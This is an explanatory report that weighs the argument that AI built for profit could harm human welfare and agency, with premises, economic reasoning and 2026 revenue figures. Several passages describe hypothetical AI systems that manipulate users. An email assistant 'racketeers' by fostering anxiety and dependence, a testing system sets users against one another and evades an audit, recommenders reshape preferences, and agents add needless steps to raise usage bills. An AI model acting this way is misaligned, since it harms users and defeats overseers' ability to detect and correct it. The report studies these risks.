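# AI systems built for profit as a risk to human welfare and agency: the argument and its assumptions

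## How AI systems are built, paid for and measured

Private companies build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people use every day, and they need those systems to earn money. For example, the owner of a video app funded by advertising might set its software to pick the clips each person is most likely to keep watching, because longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. A student might open the app at eleven in the evening, planning to stay for ten minutes, and put the phone down at two. After a term of such nights, her marks and mood might both have slipped. The app would have made money every night by doing what its owner set it to do, even though the owner wished her no harm.

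Some researchers and critics fear that AI built to earn money could damage human welfare and people's ability to direct their own lives and societies, even if no system disobeys its owner and nobody intends harm. This report examines how far economic theory, experiments and the record of companies and regulators support that fear, and whether they point to widespread harm that society can still correct or to a lasting loss of control.

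### From data to product

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers feed it text from websites, books and computer code, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

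The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not reliably useful, because its training data contain evasive and mistaken answers as well as good ones. Companies therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then with a reward signal, a number that scores each output.

That number often starts with human ratings. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Engineers collect many such judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring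 kinds more likely. Engineers commonly lower the score when the model drifts far from its earlier behaviour, which keeps its text from degenerating. The reward can also come from a second AI system that applies written rules, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

Recommender systems, software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, learn from users' behaviour. A typical system estimates how likely a person is to click on an item, watch it to the end or share it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results, and sorts the items by the total. The person's response then becomes new training data.

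A company's aims can also shape the product without any training. Before a release, staff may give two versions to different groups of users, compare how often each group comes back or pays, and keep the version that does better.

All these signals are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people really want. A company may want its assistant to give advice that turns out well, but the results become clear only months later. They affect the user and perhaps other people, and the company does not observe them. Developers need a score during training, before those results are known. A rater who spends two minutes on an answer can record whether it looked right, and the reward model can only estimate what such raters would say. A click shows that someone chose an item, but not whether they were glad of it afterwards. Even a test of computer code covers only the cases its writer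 thought of. Better measurement, such as asking users a week later, can narrow these gaps, but the later rating is still a proxy.

### Four sources of income

Advertising is the oldest of the four. A company gives a service away, or sells it cheaply, and other firms pay to appear in front of its users. Google and Meta earn most of their money this way. Chatbot companies adopted advertising late. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its first tests of advertisements in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. By the start of December the company put its advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, but that figure extrapolates from a single day. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the business had reached that rate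 on Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping, and would take a while to reach it steadily. Less than a month earlier the rate had been $2 billion.

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, usually with a cap on use, so part of this income still depends on use. When OpenAI corrected a billing error in its GPT-6.2 models in November, subscribers could expect to reach their caps 25 or 40 per cent faster, depending on the model. Gupta notes that heavy users might then buy extra credits or move to a more expensive plan.

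Other businesses buy access to a model to build into their products or use in their offices, and commonly pay by the amount of text it processes. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, depends heavily on such customers. More than 11,900 of them brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, and around 250 brought in at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Many buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own cloud customers, collect the payment, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

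The last source of revenue is work that an employer would otherwise pay people to do. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps by itself, can do a programmer's job, its seller can charge anything up to the wage the employer saves. It is hard to tell how much revenue already comes from this, because an invoice looks the same whether the tool helps a programmer or replaces one. Anthropic's own use of Claude illustrates the difficulty of telling the two apart. The company said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, yet Financial Express also reports that its headcount grew by about 170 per cent over the preceding year.

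### How large the income is

Young technology companies seldom publish full accounts. They prefer to report a run rate, which projects the revenue of a quarter, a month or even one day over a year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes the run rate as an informal measure outside standard accounting practice. OpenAI's combines the revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Unnamed people told the Journal that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The figure for two months earlier is more reliable because Friar gave it in an interview.

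Anthropic's figures are better sourced, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to file its finances with the American securities regulator. The filing shows annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). American rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but not of the months since the last full year, and the audit does not cover run rates. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in one month, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

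| Measure | Amount | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing, annual accounts subject to audit (Financial Express) |
| Anthropic, revenue from January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Amended company filing, no audit required (Financial Express) |
| Anthropic, run rate on October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing, unaudited measure (Prothom Alo) |
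| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September 2026 | close to $50 billion | Chief financial officer in an interview, unaudited (Hindustan Times) |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Unnamed sources, unaudited (Hindustan Times) |
| OpenAI, advertising run rate on Cyber Monday 2026 | $3 billion | Chief financial officer, one day's sales, unaudited (Gupta) |

Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenue directly is misleading, because the two companies appear to count revenue from partnerships differently. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $70 billion, but weeks later the Financial Times cited company documents that put it close to $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the higher number, $68 billion in one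 version, counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Anthropic lists the fees it pays to cloud companies among its costs, which suggests that its revenue includes them. If this single anonymous account is right, the two companies were nearly level on the wider count at the end of September, with OpenAI at $68 billion and Anthropic at $71 billion. On the figures each company now uses, Anthropic was about 40 per cent ahead.

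Large revenue has not yet brought steady profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of the business because about $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge. As Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains, the charge reflects a rise in the company's valuation, which increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash over 2026, according to press reports that Forlini cites. Both companies have also committed to spending far more on computing capacity than they currently earn. OpenAI's commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Anthropic's purchase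 commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, come to $900.9 billion, with much of the spending spread out to 2045.

"Built for profit" here means that the organisation which develops or runs a system needs it to earn a return, whatever its staff personally want. A company can therefore build for profit while it loses money. The term also covers firms with a charitable purpose in their charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its investors still expect a return and its suppliers expect payment.

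### Terms for use and harm

Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in clicks, minutes, messages or return visits. The student's three hours on the video app are engagement, and the company records the same number whether she enjoyed them or regretted them.

An external cost is harm from a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. People who live beside a gas-fired power station that supplies a data centre breathe its fumes whether or not they use a chatbot. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, lists such pollution among the harms that makers of AI may knowingly allow as a side effect of profit. The student's lost sleep is not an external cost, because she is a party to the transaction. If she falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the harm to the cyclist is an external cost.

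Critch and Russell call a harm societal-scale if it strikes a whole society, or if it affects individuals or groups and is widespread enough. Their example of the first kind is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the American stock market within minutes. People later intervened and reversed the damage. Their example of harm that builds up person by person is lead in food. Nobody can notice the amount in a single meal, but over years it can damage the mental health of so many people that the institutions that depend on them also suffer.

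Human welfare is how well people's lives go. What people choose in the moment may not improve it. The student chose every clip she watched, but her welfare fell. Human agency is people's ability to form their own beliefs and values, act on them, and change the course of their society. Residents who read up on a planned motorway, argue about it and vote it down are exercising agency, even if the motorway would have done them good. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier classifications, describes how people can lose agency when they hand key decisions to AI systems, or when such systems make decisions that reduce human control. The possible results it lists include a feeling of disempowerment, the loss of the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and weakened thinking. People may not notice the last two.

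Welfare and agency can diverge. Suppose a retired man asks an assistant each morning what to read, what to buy and, before a local referendum, what to make of the ballot question. The suggestions suit him. He has more free time than before, sees his friends more often and says he is happy. But the assistant's operator takes fees from certain shops and publishers and ranks their offers and articles first. The man does not know about the fees and has lost the habit of looking elsewhere, and after two years his opinions closely follow the operator's ranking. By his own report and most outward signs, his life is going well, but he is less able to form his own views, and a user satisfaction survey would not detect this. Some philosophers count self-direction as part of living well, and on their view his welfare has fallen too. Those who equate welfare with pleasant experience, or with getting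 what one wants, can say that he has lost only agency.

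## The argument and its six premises

The student lost sleep and the retired man lost the habit of judging for himself, in both cases because a product did what its owner wanted. Two such people are no danger to society. The fear that AI built for profit could damage a whole society rests on further claims about how companies develop these systems, how people respond to them and whether anyone steps in. Six premises cover those claims:

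1. Companies optimise the most widely used AI systems for commercial success.
2. Commercial success and human welfare come apart, and they come further apart under stronger optimisation.
3. These systems can change what people believe, want and do.
4. Neither companies nor governments correct the resulting harm in time.
5. The systems reach enough of life for their effects to add up across society.
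6. Dependence on the systems becomes hard to reverse.

Premises 1 to 5 support the moderate conclusion, that AI built for profit causes serious, widespread harm that society can still correct. The strong conclusion, a lasting loss of human welfare and agency that society can no longer correct, also needs premise 6.

### What each premise adds

Premise 1 does not require greed. Companies optimise a system by trying many versions and keeping those that score best. If the score is viewing time, sales or renewed subscriptions, the versions they keep will be good at producing them, even if every engineer involved would rather improve people's lives. A company can make an exception by rejecting a feature that would have made money. The premise still holds if such exceptions are rare, but it fails if companies choose between versions mainly by some other standard.

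Premise 2 is that what earns money differs from what is good for people, and that this gap widens as companies get better at pursuing money. On the student's video app, early improvements such as faster loading and better search might raise both her viewing time and her satisfaction. Once the engineers have made these improvements, the remaining ways to increase her viewing time may be ones she would not welcome, such as starting the next clip before she can put the phone down. If the gap stayed the same size however hard a company optimised, better AI would give no new reason for concern.

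According to premise 3, AI can change its customers, including what they want and what they do when the phone is off. Many other products waste people's time without changing them. Passengers annoyed by a slow lift, for example, still complain. Someone whose wants have shifted to fit the product, like the retired man with his assistant, has little reason to complain, which makes the harm harder to correct.

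Premise 4 holds even if customers leave, staff object, rivals offer something better and legislators act, provided they do so only after the harm has become serious and widespread. The equivalent premise fails for food safety, where Critch and Russell credit regulation with preventing slow poisoning by lead. The American Food and Drug Administration relies on rigorous testing, and grocery shops and pharmacies must keep legible records. When Critch and Russell wrote in 2023, the United States had no regulator of comparable reach for algorithms.

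Premise 5 concerns reach, which turns harm to individuals into harm to a society. If a product seriously harms one user in 200, it harms 5,000 people when it has a million users and 5 million when it has a billion. Some effects also appear only when many people use a product. Critch and Russell imagine a bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, where he has a relaxing walk. If a million copies of the bot each persuade someone to go at the same time, the park becomes terribly crowded for everyone.

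A longer story of theirs makes the same point about testing. A chatbot that advises people on stress does well in a six-month trial, and its users almost never regret talking to it. It then spreads until more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot advises users to get some distance from what is stressing them, and friends who all receive this advice take it much more seriously. Groups of them leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial missed this effect because it had not recruited whole groups of friends. The bot is free, so the profit motive plays no part in the damage, but a company that tested a commercial product on unconnected users could miss the same effect.

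Premise 6 is about what happens once a society notices the harm and wants to stop. Critch and Russell compare such a society to ants that feed on acacia trees. Some species eventually lose the ability to digest other food and end up protecting the trees they cannot live without. People who had stopped learning to diagnose illness or run a supply chain without AI would be in a similar position. Switching the systems off would hurt them at once, even though the systems were slowly harming them.

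### How the conclusions follow

The moderate conclusion follows in steps. Companies select systems for commercial success, which moves them away from what is good for people. Because the systems influence people's beliefs, wants and conduct, this gap affects how they live and think. The harm continues because nobody stops it early, and it affects enough people, in enough parts of their lives, to count as societal-scale.

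The argument depends on each premise. Without premise 1, AI might still do damage, but profit would not explain it. If premise 2 were false, companies would serve people by pursuing profit. Without premise 3, the argument would cover only poor products and harms to third parties, such as the fumes from a data centre's power station. These are serious but do not affect people's ability to form their own views. If companies or governments corrected problems early, the harm would be brief, and if the systems had little reach, it would stay local.

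These steps allow for a later recovery. A society could suffer ten bad years, pass a law and repair most of the damage. Premise 6 can block that recovery, but "hard to reverse" covers a wide range of difficulty. Critch and Russell describe the fossil fuel industry as a human creation that is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many jurisdictions. Shutting it down is still possible, however, and a dependence that takes thirty years and a great deal of money to undo would support only a long-lasting form of the moderate conclusion. The strong conclusion requires that withdrawal would do more harm than society could bear, or that people lose the ability or the wish to withdraw. Premise 3 helps explain how they could lose the wish, since voters who have come to like their situation will not vote to change it.

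An argument with six premises can fail in many places. If premises 1 to 5 each have an 80 per cent chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. Adding premise 6 with the same probability lowers it to about 26 per cent. In practice the premises are linked. A company that earns a great deal from a harmful system can afford more lobbying against correction and more marketing to extend its reach, so evidence for premises 1 and 2 also makes premises 4 and 5 more likely. The premises are also matters of degree, and a weak effect on what people believe may still matter if it reaches billions.

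### Who is accountable for the harm

Critch and Russell sort societal-scale harms by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineers, who trace possible failures through a tree of questions whose answers cover every case. In the table, "no" gives the type of harm shown in that row, and "yes" leads to the next row. For the last question, each answer gives a different type.

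| Question about the AI's creators | Answer | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | No | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks |
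| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | Worse than expected | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | No | Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that its own staff have warned about |
| Are they primarily state actors? | No | Criminal weaponisation | Criminals adapt delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
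| Are they primarily state actors? | Yes | State weaponisation | A state uses armed drones for mass killing |

This scheme covers every case, though Critch and Russell concede that this alone does not make it useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their scheme is useful because it links different kinds of responsibility to different remedies. It also covers harm without any single responsible creator, such as harm from the production web, a hypothetical network of automated companies that no longer need people.

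"Willful indifference" is the type closest to the fear about AI built for profit. The creators expect an unintended harm and allow it as a side effect of a main goal such as profit or influence. Besides pollution, Critch and Russell list resource depletion, mental illness, misinformation and injustice as possible results. They add that indifference makes the less deliberate types of harm more likely. Even if some employees detect a problem, a company that already profits greatly from its strategy may find it hard to change unless it faces exposure or outside intervention.

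The match is only partial, because AI built for profit can also do harm that its makers did not foresee. The owner of the student's video app may not know that her marks have fallen, and the harm is then "worse than expected". If the company's researchers later report that late viewing damages students' sleep and the company carries on, the harm becomes a case of willful indifference. Premises 1 to 3 can be true in both situations. The difference matters for premise 4, because a company that does not know about the harm needs better measurement, while one that knows and does not care needs outside pressure.

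### Two stories and the idea of racketeering

Critch and Russell illustrate the two situations with fictional companies. In the Cynical Email Helper, a technology company with more than a billion users releases a feature that drafts replies to email. Many users cannot see the reasoning behind the drafts, so the company adds a private explanation to each one. For example, Julia invites a user to a party at eight. The helper drafts a reply accepting the invitation and asking to arrive at nine. In the explanation, it reminds the user of a meeting with Kevin that lasts until 8:30, and advises against mentioning the meeting because Julia might be jealous or offended.

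The helper gets positive feedback whenever the user sends its draft. The story gives no figures, but suppose users send 40 per cent of drafts that come with a neutral explanation and 44 per cent of those with a warning about how the recipient might react. Training then favours warnings. Nervous users feel that the helper is supporting them through a tricky situation, and it gradually gives more advice to keep secrets and avoid giving offence. Much of the population becomes anxious about writing to other people. As frank messages become rare, people also take offence more easily, so a warning that was exaggerated at first can become sound advice. Years pass before everyone notices. The makers wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as measuring product use.

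Critch and Russell call this kind of behaviour racketeering. A system whose training objective rises with engagement might learn to create new problems for its users so that they rely on it more, either by debilitating them or by raising what other people expect of them. The email helper does both. Racketeering differs from deception, in which a system that learns from user feedback tricks people into thinking it is more helpful than it is. By contrast, the email helper's users may be right that they now need it.

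Racketeering ordinarily means a crime, such as a gang charging shopkeepers for protection from damage that the gang itself would do. An AI system can racketeer without planning to if some of its outputs create problems, the problems bring users back, and training reinforces whatever brings them back. Racketeering is most profitable when users return to the same company for relief. If any rival's assistant could calm an anxious user equally well, the company that caused the anxiety would share the benefit with its competitors.

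That condition holds in Harmful A/B Testing, the story that illustrates willful indifference. A company, X-corp, uses an automated system that tests new settings and keeps those that expand the company's user base. The system learns that X-corp gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. This produces a network effect, in which each new user gives others a stronger reason to join, and X-corp earns a lot of money.

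Some employees complain that the company has too few checks on whether its testing benefits users, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. One of them gets an outside non-profit organisation to audit the company. The auditors find no fault, because the testing system is too opaque for them to find conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. No regulation requires X-corp to make the system intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that the technology to do so doesn't exist. X-corp goes on expanding and harming its users. The example illustrates premise 4, since employees' concern, outside scrutiny and the law all fail to stop the harm.

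The stories show how the premises could fit together, but they are not evidence that the premises are true. Real users might find constant warnings tiresome and switch the helper off. A real testing system might find easier ways to attract customers long before it found one that set them against each other. The X-corp story also depends on auditors examining only the software. An auditor who could not understand the testing system might still survey the company's users or compare them with people who had never joined.

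### Other versions of the fear

Russell had already made a version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), with the algorithms that select social media content as his example. In a passage quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he grants that these algorithms are not particularly intelligent. Their power comes from their direct influence on billions of people, which is premise 5. He repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, which New Statesman (2021) reviewed. The designers expected to maximise clicks by showing people more of what they already liked. On Russell's account, the algorithms learned to change the users instead, because it is easier to pick items that more predictable people will click on, and people with more extreme preferences seemed more predictable.

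In this strong form of premise 3, the algorithm raises its score by changing people. The six-premise argument needs only the weaker claim that regularly seeing items chosen for clicks changes people, whether or not the change leads to more clicks.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the general principle behind premise 2. Engineers usually build AI to pursue a fixed objective, but people are very unlikely to be able to specify what they want completely and correctly. The more capable the machine, the more damage an incomplete objective can do. Russell's general argument does not need premise 1, because profit is only one such objective and a hospital or a ministry could make the same mistake. Much of the essay concerns a different danger, that machines will take control to secure their objectives. But Russell has also applied the principle to ordinary companies. He told the NZ Herald that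 the fossil fuel industry resembles an AI system with human components, which society set up to maximise profit, "and it has won".

On premise 4, Russell thinks the market is unlikely to sort good systems from bad, partly because of network effects and external costs. He bases premise 6 on human laziness. Even well-designed machines might leave humanity a race of "lotus eaters", progressively enfeebled as AI takes over the management of civilisation. The machines could offer to do less so that people keep up their skills, but because effort is tiring, people might choose to build machines that are a little more helpful than they should be.

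As a remedy, he proposes AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Such a system would have less reason to deceive its user, since deception would distort the behaviour it learns from. But Critch and Russell acknowledge that the simplest form of this design does not deal with technology that changes the preferences the system is trying to learn.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew base their whole case on that difficulty. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), they argue that AI far more capable than people would cause them to lose control of their future, even if it did what its users intended and sought no power for itself. Intentions form partly through contact with others, so a system that helps someone choose also influences what she will want next time. She might not notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't.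 That feeling was a reasonable guide for most of human history, but the three researchers expect highly capable AI to make it unreliable.

Mitelut and colleagues define agency by the goals a person can still select and pursue in the future for her own well-being. One function calculates how much each goal contributes to her total agency, and another updates the total after an action. An action that removes or weakens a goal incurs a penalty, which designers could set high enough to forbid any loss. The calculation can include everyone the action affects. They want AI to compute agency separately from reward, because they expect a system that combines the two to give up agency for reward.

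To illustrate the loss, Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who repeatedly choose among four actions. All four are equally rewarding in the long run, and their values drift at random. An AI system works out the best action at each step and nudges its value upwards. In one version, the nudge has only 1/200 of the force of the random changes. Within 10,000 steps, the simulated person has in effect one choice left, though average total reward is much higher than without the AI. Similarly, the retired man's alternatives disappear while things go well by the measure the system tracks.

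Such a weak influence can matter because it always pushes in the same direction, while random changes largely cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value is typically about 100 away from where it started. A steady push of 1/200 at each step adds 50 over the same period.

The authors call the simulations relatively trivial, and the simulated people, as described, lack the wish to keep their options open that real people often have. One reader objected on these grounds that people value having several good options, so an AI that had learned human values would respect that. Mitelut replied that agency needs priority over other values, and that biology sets no hard limit on how far human values can change. His reply depends on a strong form of premise 3. If AI can wear away the wish for options, learning what people value today offers little lasting protection, but if that wish is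 robust, the reader is right. *Position* (2024), a later version of the paper, proposes only that agency "may need to be" a separate objective.

In this version of the fear, the AI already does what its users intend, so premise 1 and the commercial gap in premise 2 are unnecessary. Its conclusion is the strong one, which requires that people miss the loss until it is too late (premise 4), that the systems are everywhere (premise 5) and that the lost options do not return (premise 6).

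Eisikovits, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023) that people who leave judgements to algorithms will get worse at making them because they get less practice. His examples include deciding whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. He adds that recommendation engines replace chance discoveries with prediction, and that if chatbots put an end to writing assignments, universities will lose a key tool for teaching critical thinking. He calls the danger existential in a philosophical sense, meaning that humanity would survive but its way of living would be poorer.

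The essay offers reasoning and examples but no measurements. Eisikovits does not need premises 1 and 2, because disuse would weaken judgement just as surely if a charity ran the algorithms. He needs premise 3, because the systems change what people can do, and premise 5, because the loss has to be general. He also needs premise 4, since schools and employers could insist on practice. Premise 6 is optional for him. A person can often recover a skill by using it again, although a generation that had never learned it might have nobody to teach them. Eisikovits dismissed talk of catastrophe partly because the AI of 2023 carried out specific tasks and did not make broad judgements. Companies have since started to sell AI agents, which weakens his reassurance and makes his point about disuse apply more widely.

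Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, instead argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to accumulate power and wealth. On this view, harm can arise when AI gives its owners exactly what they want, even if nothing goes wrong with a proxy. The argument therefore needs only a loose form of premise 1 that covers power-hungry governments as well as companies, and it replaces premise 2 with a conflict between the owners' interests and everyone else's. It can do without premise 3, since a company can gain power through wealth alone, but it relies on premises 4 and 5. Lazar and colleagues complicate premise 4 by arguing that the regulations industry leaders had called for would further strengthen those leaders' power.

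They do not accept premise 6 as a description of the present. They write that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", and they ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building the most powerful systems at all. Their disagreement with Russell has practical consequences. If a company learned to measure its users' welfare accurately and trained its AI to improve it, that would largely address Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives, but not the worry that a few people hold so much power over everyone else.

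## Why profit and human welfare can come apart

A company usually has to get its money from people who are free to refuse. A baker who mixes chalk into her flour will lose her customers to the bakery across the road, so even a selfish baker has reason to bake good bread. Adam Smith made this argument in 1776, writing that people do not owe their dinner to "the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) quotes him in its defence of markets. Anyone who accepts premise 2, that commercial success and human welfare diverge, has to explain why AI would differ from bread.

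Economists have turned Smith's argument into a theorem. If buyers and sellers are all too small to influence prices, everyone knows what they are buying, and everything people care about has a price, then no rearrangement of the resulting trades could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem does not cover fairness, since an economy in which one family owns almost everything can meet this standard. It also takes people's wants as given and measures their welfare by how fully they get what they want.

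Some sales of AI come close to meeting these conditions. A software firm that buys AI-written code can test it, see what it cost and switch to a rival seller within days, so the seller has to provide code that works. Premise 2 is weak in such cases, and its defenders need to show that many other products are different.

### Where the conditions fail

The baker's customers bear nearly all the consequences of buying her bread, but AI often affects people who never chose to use it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the examples of systems that spy on people, treat applicants for jobs or loans unfairly, or create echo chambers that damage democracy. Suppose a landlord pays $20 for a tool that screens applicants and saves him $50 worth of work. The tool costs the seller $5 to run. It wrongly rejects one applicant, who loses $100 while she looks for another flat. The landlord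 gains $30 and the seller $15, but together the three are $55 worse off. Competition between sellers would add to the damage, because a lower price would attract more landlords. Effects on outsiders can also be good. Korinek and Balwit mention tools for scientific discovery, which may benefit society far more than they benefit their developers, and companies will tend to build too few of them.

Buyers may also be unable to judge quality. A man who asks a chatbot whether a mole on his arm needs a doctor may not learn for years whether the answer was good. If careful checking adds two cents to the cost of each answer, users who cannot tell a checked answer from an unchecked one will not pay the extra, and the careful company must lose money or stop checking. Companies will then compete on what users can see, such as speed, fluency and a friendly tone. Published tests and liability for bad advice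 can reduce this problem. Large customers can also protect themselves better than small ones. A hospital, unlike a household, can test a system on a thousand old cases before buying it.

Even well-informed buyers can make choices they later regret. One common pattern is what economists call present bias. Suppose the student with the video app gives full weight to the present moment and half weight to anything later. Another hour of clips tonight would bring her a benefit of 3 tonight and a loss of 4 tomorrow. In the morning, both are in the future, so she halves both, compares 1.5 with 2, and plans to stop. At eleven that evening, she halves only the loss, compares 3 with 2, and keeps watching. An app funded by advertising earns money from her evening choice. Other companies can sell her a phone lock in the morning, but she has to think of buying it. Regret is imperfect evidence of harm,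 though, because people also regret pleasant evenings that did them no damage.

All these problems are worse when people cannot easily leave. Someone whose assistant has held his files, contacts and habits for two years would find it hard to switch to another. Suppose a rival offers a service worth 10 to him, and he puts the trouble of moving at 6. His present supplier can keep him with anything worth more than 4, so it has room to raise its price, show him more advertisements or spend less on quality. Companies that foresee this may compete hard for new customers by offering early discounts, which make up for some of what users lose later. Leaving a social network is harder still, because a user who moves alone leaves her friends behind.

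### What each source of income rewards

When advertising funds a product, the person who uses it is not the customer who pays for it. Suppose an hour of use brings in 10 cents from advertisers and costs 3 cents in computing. The company earns 7 cents from each additional hour, whether or not the user is glad he spent it, and loses revenue only if he stops coming back. Because advertisers pay to influence what people buy, a chatbot company also has a reason to bias its advice, as the operator of the retired man's assistant did.

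With a flat subscription, the same extra hour brings in no revenue and still costs the company 3 cents. Like a gym, the company profits most from subscribers who use the product little and renew anyway. It has less reason to prolong a session, but more reason to make cancelling difficult or to make users feel they could not manage without the product. It also has a reason to leave them satisfied at the end of the month. Usage caps restore some of the incentive to increase use.

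According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, a Q&A with the firm's co-founder, charging by use and charging by value are becoming standard in AI. A seller that charges by use earns more when its answers are long and its agents take needless steps. But most of its customers are businesses that examine their invoices and can compare suppliers' bills.

A seller that charges for work an employee would otherwise do has the strongest reason to serve its customer well, since few employers will keep paying for bad work. The harms tend to fall on other people, such as the worker who loses the job and the callers who must now take their complaints to an automated system. Korinek and Balwit class the resulting fall in wages as a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that operates through prices. Employers or their customers gain what workers lose this way, so total income need not fall,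 but many people can still end up much poorer.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit complain that writers on AI alignment often want systems to do what "we" want without making clear who "we" are. They say a system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society as a whole, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

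Direct alignment can fail because the operator has not worked out what she wants or does not convey it properly, or because the system does not carry it out. In one of the paper's examples, Ted builds a tool to screen job applications and removes race from the data to make the tool fair. The tool still makes biased choices because it uses names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race.

Korinek and Balwit's other main example is Mark, who builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed, and they treat the case as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system a goal too narrow to capture what he cared about. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, which they treat as a failure of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both versions,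 but better engineering could help the dismayed Mark, while it would only bring the indifferent Mark more engagement. Society needs norms, laws or different market incentives to change the indifferent Mark's conduct.

Premise 2 is a claim about social alignment when the operator is a company that needs to earn a return. One difficulty, which Korinek and Balwit discuss at length, is that society has no complete set of goals. If three people vote on three options in pairs, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Condorcet observed this in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under mild conditions, every way of combining individual rankings has a flaw of this kind unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. Where people disagree,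 a claim that profit has damaged "society" may reflect one group's preferences.

They also do not want to reduce external costs to zero. A system that creates great value and displaces some workers may be worth having if society would choose that balance. They are wary of leaving that choice to a well-meaning operator, because an altruist who runs a system for the good of all but is wrong about what others want becomes a dictator.

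### A firm that can help its users or hook them

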